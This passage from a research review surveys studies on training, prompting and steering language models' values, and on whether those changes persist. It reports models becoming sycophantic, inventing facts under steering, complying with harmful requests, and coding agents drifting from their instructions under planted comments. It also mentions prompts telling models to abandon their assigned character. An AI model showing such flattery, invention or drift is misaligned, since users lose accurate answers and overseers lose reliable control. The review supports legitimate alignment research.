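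Choi and colleagues then told the models, in a single sentence, to disregard the risky value. For example, one such sentence said that the model may value universalism but should disregard it in this context. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (declines the request) to 5 (fully carries it out).

| Harm (value to disregard) | Untrained, no instruction | Untrained, disregard value | Value-trained, no instruction | Value-trained, disregard value | Value-trained, told to be safe |
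|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 4.31 | 3.96 | 4.10 | 2.45 | 2.87 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.51 | 3.39 | 3.43 | 2.69 | 2.91 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.94 | 3.55 | 3.50 | 2.65 | 2.87 |

In the value-trained copies, asking the model to hold back a value worked better than a general instruction to be helpful and safe. This is consistent with the value causing the harm, but the experiment didn't test an unrelated value, and asking the model to hold back anything might make it more careful. In three newer models without value training (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 7B), the general safety instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons.

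More surprisingly, the columns without an instruction show that the value-trained copies were slightly less harmful than the untrained model in all three categories, even though Choi and colleagues picked these categories for their strong links with a value. Value training made the models more toxic when they finished sentences, but apparently no more willing to carry out harmful requests.

### Fifteen traits in eight models

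Arora and colleagues used DPO with LoRA to train eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on 15 conversational traits. They started from four existing collections of preference pairs and had their judge list the values in both answers of each pair. For each trait, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and marked that answer as chosen. This gave between 637 pairs (violence) and 66,509 (empathy).

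The table shows how often the judge found the target value in the models' answers, averaged over the 15 values. The prompt told the model to express the value.

| Model | No change | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo-2, pretrained | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo, pretrained | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1, after SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
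| OLMo-2, after SFT | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo-2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the five post-trained models, DPO alone raised the target value only from about 3% to 4%. A prompt raised it to between 16% and 54%, and adding DPO to the prompt raised it by another 3 to 6 points. The prompt had no effect on the pretrained models until they had been trained with DPO, probably because the training also taught them to follow instructions.

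Training might have had a larger effect with other settings. These results use a β of 0.1, which keeps the model fairly close to its original version. With a β of 0.01, training and prompting together raised creativity from 22% to 51% of answers and open-mindedness from 17% to 55%, averaged over all eight models. More data didn't reliably help. Curiosity had 15,758 pairs but appeared in 14% of answers, while justice had 3,590 pairs and appeared in 50%. The test may have favoured justice, because it asked for essays, raps and other texts about political issues.

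Some values regularly appeared together. Models trained and prompted for creativity often expressed innovation too, and the same was true of empathy and understanding, justice and fairness, and honesty and transparency. Many of these pairs are near-synonyms, so the judge may have given two names to one quality. In the post-trained models, respect, understanding and inclusivity were among the most common values for nearly every target, even violence, so they look more like how these models usually respond than an effect of training for the target value.

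Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, hardly changed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed more. The average TruthfulQA score fell in all three pretrained models and rose in two of the three instruction-tuned ones.

### More refusals, and more validation

Arora and colleagues then gave the models 500 harmful instructions from a benchmark called AdvBench. Averaged over the eight models, refusals rose after training and prompting for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy. They dropped when the target was deception, violence or creativity. The drop was largest for creativity, which may be because a model asked to be creative treats a harmful request as a writing exercise, though the study didn't test this.

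It is also unclear how much of this comes from training. The test included the prompt naming the value, and in the post-trained models that prompt accounted for most of the increase in the value. A model told to care about legality would probably refuse more illegal requests even without this training.

The side effect common to all 15 target values was a change in tone. With training and prompting, the models became more empathetic and more validating towards the user. Aiming for open-mindedness gave Mistral the strongest expressions of empathy and emotion, and aiming for humour led it to talk as if it had a body. Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic, but their test measured humanlike and validating language. Telling someone that their frustration makes sense is not in itself harmful flattery, as agreeing that the Earth is flat would be.

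### Why the two studies disagree on safety

Choi and colleagues report that value training makes models less safe, and Arora and colleagues report that training for positive values makes them safer. The studies differ in at least four ways:

- **Starting model.** Llama-2 7B had only been pretrained, so it had little habit of refusing that training could strengthen. Five of Arora and colleagues' eight models had been through post-training.
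- **Data.** One study used arguments about divisive issues. The other used pairs of chatbot answers, partly from collections built to make models harmless, so an answer that expressed honesty or legality may often have been a refusal too.
- **Values.** An extreme profile for power also gives benevolence and universalism the lowest rating. Training for empathy doesn't ask the model to stop caring about anything else.
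- **Measure.** Finishing a nasty sentence is a different task from refusing a harmful request.

The two studies probably differ mainly because they used different measures. Their results hardly conflict on harmful requests, which both tested, because Choi and colleagues' value-trained copies were slightly less harmful than the untrained model in the three categories they compared.

An experiment could settle this by training the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of one model on each kind of data, for the same few values. Each trained model would need a control trained on the same texts with shuffled value labels. All the models would then complete toxic sentences and answer harmful requests, with no value named in the prompt. If toxicity rose just as much with shuffled labels, the cause would be the arguments in the texts rather than the values. If it rose only in the pretrained version,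 the result would be weak evidence about the chatbots people use.

### Warmth, flattery and wrong answers

The clearest evidence on flattery comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Warmth isn't one of Schwartz's values, but it is close to benevolence and to the empathy in Arora and colleagues' study. The researchers had GPT-4o write warmer versions of 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations. They instructed it to keep every fact unchanged while adding reassurance, validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend (the instructions appear in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*).

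The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. Only Llama-8B is in the size range used in most research on changing values. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before fine-tuning, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the task. Fine-tuning raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest rise on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on general knowledge (4.9).

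The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by adding "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the overall average.

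Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The likely cause is therefore warmth, or something that comes with it in the rewritten texts. The researchers checked 50 rewritten messages against the originals, but a sample that small might miss a slight softening of corrections across thousands of responses. They suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns one may lose some of the other.

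Prompting a model to be warm could also cause errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training. This matters for values like benevolence, which a developer could encourage through either prompting or training.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed about the same, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Refusals on AdvBench didn't change either, whereas Arora and colleagues found a rise for empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included refusals among the responses they rewrote and tested the models without a prompt asking for warmth. Their result suggests that more empathy does not by itself make a model refuse more.

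Arora and colleagues' stable test scores are also less reassuring, because scores on the same two tests were stable here while the models were making more mistakes. A before-and-after check for a value like benevolence should therefore include factual questions from users who are upset or mistaken, preferably both.

### What steering changes besides its target

Steering has similar problems. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered towards goals such as fewer invented facts or less social bias, then used 18 datasets to measure what else had changed. They summarise the side effects as the square root of the average squared change, so both improvements and losses increase this figure.

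Steering changed reasoning by less than 2 points. The largest changes were in social behaviour, which includes flattery and pretending to be human, and in moral and political judgements. The average change was above 10 points in Llama and around 5 in the other two models. Steering the models to contradict their source texts less moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest shifts were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. Steering can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes when it is aimed at something else.

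Two steering vectors with the same goal could have different side effects, even in the same model. When the goal was to stop Llama from making unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the source text, while contrastive addition increased them. A developer therefore can't assume that a new vector against unsupported claims will have the same side effects as an earlier one.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was often stronger, but the side effects often more than doubled. Steering only when the input seemed relevant gave a better balance between strength and side effects for most goals. It worked badly for social bias, because the test questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the steering switched on too often. Conditional steering with a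 value vector could have the same problem, since requests for advice don't always look as if they involve a value.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) offers a possible reason why the same steering helps some answers and harms others. In Gemma-3-12B, activity linked to related behaviours, such as overclaiming and giving in to pressure, separated harmful from helpful cases with a score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that steering also disturbs those behaviours, but the link is moderate and doesn't show that they cause the harm.

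### Steering compared with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of methods. It covers 23 methods on Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with up to 500 target concepts, and averages eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage on this average.

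The table shows some results for the 2B model. A judge scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the losses are relative to the unmodified model. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in target, English | Gain in target, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
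|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR, the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, had the largest gain but often made answers less relevant to the question. The plain average difference, which many studies of values use, did poorly on both gain and relevance. In other languages, its intended effect stayed the same but its damage more than doubled. Someone who tested only whether a vector still raises the target value in Spanish would miss the added damage.

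These numbers may not apply directly to values. Many of the concepts have nothing to do with the user's question, so expressing them almost inevitably makes an answer less relevant, whereas a value such as security is often relevant to a question about savings. Yang and colleagues also steered at layer 20 in both models for all single-layer methods, which may not suit every method. And weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they seem to depend on what the vector represents rather than on the disturbance itself.

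### Strong steering and invented facts

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied how increasing the steering strength affects longer texts. They steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used 100 contrast pairs for each steering vector.

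Quality fell substantially in all models at steering strengths above 2. The models first invented facts that fit the target. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment sometimes reported good news that wasn't in the source, and negative steering added bad news. At higher strengths, they just repeated words associated with the target. Steering sentiment led to more invention than steering readability, probably because a text can be simplified without changing its content, while it is hard to make a gloomy article cheerful without misrepresenting it. Most values are more like sentiment in this respect.

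The strength at which steering began to damage the text also depended on what it targeted. In Llama 8B, summaries steered for sentiment stayed close to the reference summaries up to a strength of about 1.5, but those steered for toxicity got worse above 1. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their text got worse.

Prompting had almost no effect on quality but gave weaker control in small models. Combining prompting with steering allowed the steering to be weaker. In Gemma 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one. The combination gave the best balance overall, though at high strengths it could damage the text more than steering alone. Braun and colleagues also tried not steering tokens whose activations already showed enough of the target, which reduced the damage but also weakened control.

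Nobody seems to have run the same test with value vectors. The equivalent failure would be a model steered towards security inventing a lawsuit or a market crash to justify keeping the user's savings in the bank. A grammar check, like the one Jin and colleagues used for ConVA, wouldn't catch this, because the invented facts appear before the text breaks down. A rater would have to compare the advice with what the user wrote.

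## Whether the change survives opposing prompts and further training

A changed value that transfers to new tasks may still not survive a user who contradicts it, a long conversation or another round of training. Each method has a different weakness. Steering works only while it is switched on, and a later message can contradict a prompt. Further training can undo a change to the weights, and developers often retrain a model to add a skill or fix a fault.

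### Training a character into the weights

AI companies use character training to shape how their assistants behave, but haven't published the full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version and tested whether the characters held up under pressure. They gave 11 characters to each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Most of the characters are ways of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three are closer to values. One puts the flourishing of humanity first, one loves all living beings, and one hides harmful intentions behind helpful-sounding advice.

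The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then treats the larger model's answers as chosen and the smaller model's own answers as rejected.
3. The resulting model writes about itself and talks to itself. It produces 10,000 reflections, such as a biography in the style of Wikipedia, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. SFT on these texts is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

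Both training steps use LoRA. To see what had changed, the researchers told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which, and a judge inferred the choice from the answer. They repeated this with about 150 traits to rank the traits by each model's preference. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character, so the same constitution gave different models similar preferences.

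### Telling the model to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues then added instructions to 500 prompts, for example telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". They used a classifier to identify which of the 11 characters each answer expressed, which is hard if the model has gone back to sounding like an ordinary assistant.

Characters created with a system prompt broke easily. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average, and completing all three of its steps worked better than stopping after DPO.

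In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The classifier's F1 scores measure how well the character showed in that reply.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The first test favors the trained model over the prompted one. A system prompt asks the model to play a role, so a prompted model that stops when told to ignore role-play is just following the later instruction. That instruction doesn't apply to the trained model, which wasn't asked to play a role. Asking each model directly to stop being sarcastic would be a fairer comparison.

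The results are also mainly about style. The scores are averages over all 11 characters, and a classifier can recognise a poetic answer regardless of what it recommends. A model could keep its loving tone under opposing prompts or further training and still give different advice.

Nor does the poor result for steering in Qwen apply to every steering method, since ConVA worked in Llama-2-7b-chat even against an opposing prompt.

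Some evidence from larger models suggests that trained traits can resist harmful prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. When they told the model to act as a careless medical adviser, its average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while a comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt for a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore prompts. But the trained model refused more often on alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), which may explain some of its resistance.

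### When a prompt opposes a trained value

Values set by a prompt seem to last longer when they agree with the model's training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on a series of 12 programming tasks. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, for example by telling the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. In some runs, the code included comments in favour of the other value.

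When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was violating it in every run. It hardly drifted when the two preferences were swapped. Haiku 4.5 also stopped following instructions that favoured usefulness over privacy or convenience over security, but only under pressure from the comments. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes gave up privacy for usefulness.

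The pattern fits the idea that trained values compete with prompted ones. But the asymmetry may partly reflect how persuasive the comments were, because some were written to look like mandatory legal notices, and an agent might reasonably give those more weight than an old instruction. The comments also accumulated as the agent worked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer session from that of repeated arguments.

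*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most recent models kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task, even under direct pressure, but often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from its own goal. A value set by a prompt might be similarly fragile when a model takes over another agent's work.

### Long conversations

Models can also drift without anyone arguing against their instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a common explanation is that the original instruction has less influence as the conversation adds more text for the model to attend to. The closest evidence on values comes from Kim and colleagues' 100-turn conversations,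 where the effect of the benevolence instruction faded.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B move from those of the usual assistant during a conversation. The activations moved away most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

*ContextEcho* (2026), however, finds that 17 of 23 leading models drifted in long coding sessions by at least 0.30 on a scale where the largest drift was 1.00. Neither study measured values, and their results may differ because *ContextEcho* measured models' tone and how they described themselves, and used session transcripts that other models had written. Summarising the earlier conversation did not reliably reset the drift, but a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual tone in every model.

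Fine-tuning may hold up better than prompting over the course of a conversation. *Point of Order* (2025) measured how recognisable each speaker remained in simulated civic debates. Recognisability drifted by an average of 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning, though fine-tuning reduced drift in only 12 of 18 comparisons. Some fine-tuned speakers became more recognisable over time, perhaps because the training examples included earlier dialogue. If so, training a value on long conversations as well as single questions might make it last longer.

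### Which training stage sets a model's values

Knowing when models acquire their values helps show which kinds of later training might undo a change. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion) through post-training. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. A "value" in this study is therefore a stance on an issue, which is narrower than one of Schwartz's values.

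Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances early in training. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had picked up the most common stance in each dataset, although neither dataset was designed to teach one. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

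Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with DPO, PPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and SimPO (which resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the model). In their results on climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than the 0.15 from training on Alpaca, so their conclusion that this training changed values little or not at all is too strong. Many other changes were small, though, probably because the chosen and rejected answers in common preference datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style.

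The researchers tested this explanation with pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the chosen answers were supportive, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO had no effect. When the chosen answers were opposed, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Later preference training is therefore most likely to undo a value change if its pairs differ on that value. Later SFT seems riskier, because even data meant only to teach instruction-following can shift a model's stances.

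*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 analysis of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, also found that DPO changed values. The model's developers have released copies from every training stage. The analysis ranks 265 values using 43,960 queries, each involving an implicit choice between two values. The ranking changed most during DPO and the second of two SFT stages. It changed little during reinforcement learning, which used only tasks with checkable answers. Values related to safety, such as age appropriateness, rose during SFT and then fell during DPO.

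Some of this may be a change in how readily the model refuses. For many values, the answers that counted as most favourable were refusals, so a model that refused less would appear to lose all of those values at once. With new queries and answers designed to avoid refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together, though less closely. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a sample of the DPO data shifted the model towards safety by more than the original pairs had shifted it away.

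Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished models on safety tests. This fits the finding that SFT has a large influence, but the tests covered behaviour such as cheating and unsafe answers rather than how the models prioritise values.

The internal directions used in steering may be more durable than the behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors built from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 still steered the same character traits after post-training. If the same holds for value vectors, which this experiment didn't test, developers may not need to rebuild them after every model update.

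### Reverting to earlier behaviour

Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, called a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity". They saved copies of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than training an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, so the model returned to its earlier behaviour more easily than it moved away from it. They argue that further training undoes the effects of fine-tuning first because fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. They also found that models trained more thoroughly to give aligned answers deteriorated faster when trained in the opposite direction.

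*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some training examples, especially those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would say, cause much more reversion than others. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that reversion can be incomplete. Even after Gemma-2-2B's behaviour had returned to its starting point, the probabilities it gave to its earlier training texts still reflected how long it had trained on them. The longer that earlier training had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. A value that seems to have disappeared may therefore be easy to bring back.

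*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tests most directly whether a trained value lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, using either documents such as institutional reports or questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows both versions' scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

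| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage almost disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was also unfair, because the document version had trained on about 27 times as many tokens about compassion.

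The scores also measure more than compassion. Both versions scored higher after 5,000 unrelated training examples than after 2,500, and in another experiment, ordinary instruction training alone raised a pretrained model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The unrelated training may have taught the models to answer better while weakening their compassion. Giving the same unrelated training to a copy that had never seen the compassion data would separate the two effects.

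The table hardly supports Brazilek and Tidmarsh's claim that the change survives later fine-tuning. A test of compassion towards people supports it better. After further instruction training, a model trained on the animal documents still scored higher on this test than one trained on documents about urban density.

### Larger models and conflicting examples

Midtraining is training on documents between pretraining and post-training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well its effects last in models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their main experiment, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose crews for trading ships. It first trained on 190 million tokens about a charter with rules for sharing work fairly, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew.

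In new cases where price and the charter conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that put price above the charter, this fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so asking a model about its values after further training could miss a large change in what it does.

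The 2% figure makes the midtraining look more fragile than it was. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so only the 164 examples in the 2% showed which to prefer. They were also in the same format as the test. Still, a similar number of good examples, roughly 120, reversed most emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, so a small amount of clear evidence can apparently override a great deal of earlier training. Most results for individual conditions come from a single training run.

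Other work on midtraining gives conflicting results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave well, and another copy trained on ones in which they behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but they did not differ consistently in chat or as agents. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small Claude model on documents about the company's written principles and on high-quality example answers, and the resulting gains survived reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports effects that remained after post-training.

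Much of the difference may come from what the later training rewarded. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the model had learned earlier, while OpenAI's used mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The documents also differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the harder case, in which later training directly opposes the earlier training. They fine-tuned their trait-trained model to give bad medical advice. Its score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts (0.31 and 0.35). Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, the resistance may come from long training of any kind rather than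 from the traits.

### Tests on values, style and safety

The table shows what each kind of durability test measured. A dash means no such test seems to exist, or it wouldn't apply.

| Method | Opposing prompts or pressure | Long conversations | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Values (Saebo and colleagues) | Values (Kim and colleagues) | – |
| Steering | Values (Jin and colleagues), mostly style (Maiya and colleagues) | – | Character traits (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*) |
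| SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning | Mostly style (Maiya and colleagues), safety (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Style (*Point of Order*) | One value (Brazilek and Tidmarsh), political stances (Bhatia and colleagues), safety (Jagadeesh and colleagues) |
| Midtraining on documents | – | – | One value (Brazilek and Tidmarsh), an invented motive (Baines and colleagues), safety (OpenAI, Kutasov and colleagues) |

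Nobody appears to have tested whether the survey-trained models of Nie and colleagues, or the value adapters of Poole and Jahanbakhsh, keep their values under further training. A fairly small experiment could train the model whose security value was lowered, and its control, on a few thousand ordinary instructions and repeat the Reddit dilemmas every few hundred examples. If the two models' verdicts converged while their survey ratings stayed apart, the model would have kept the survey answers it learned but lost the change in its verdicts.
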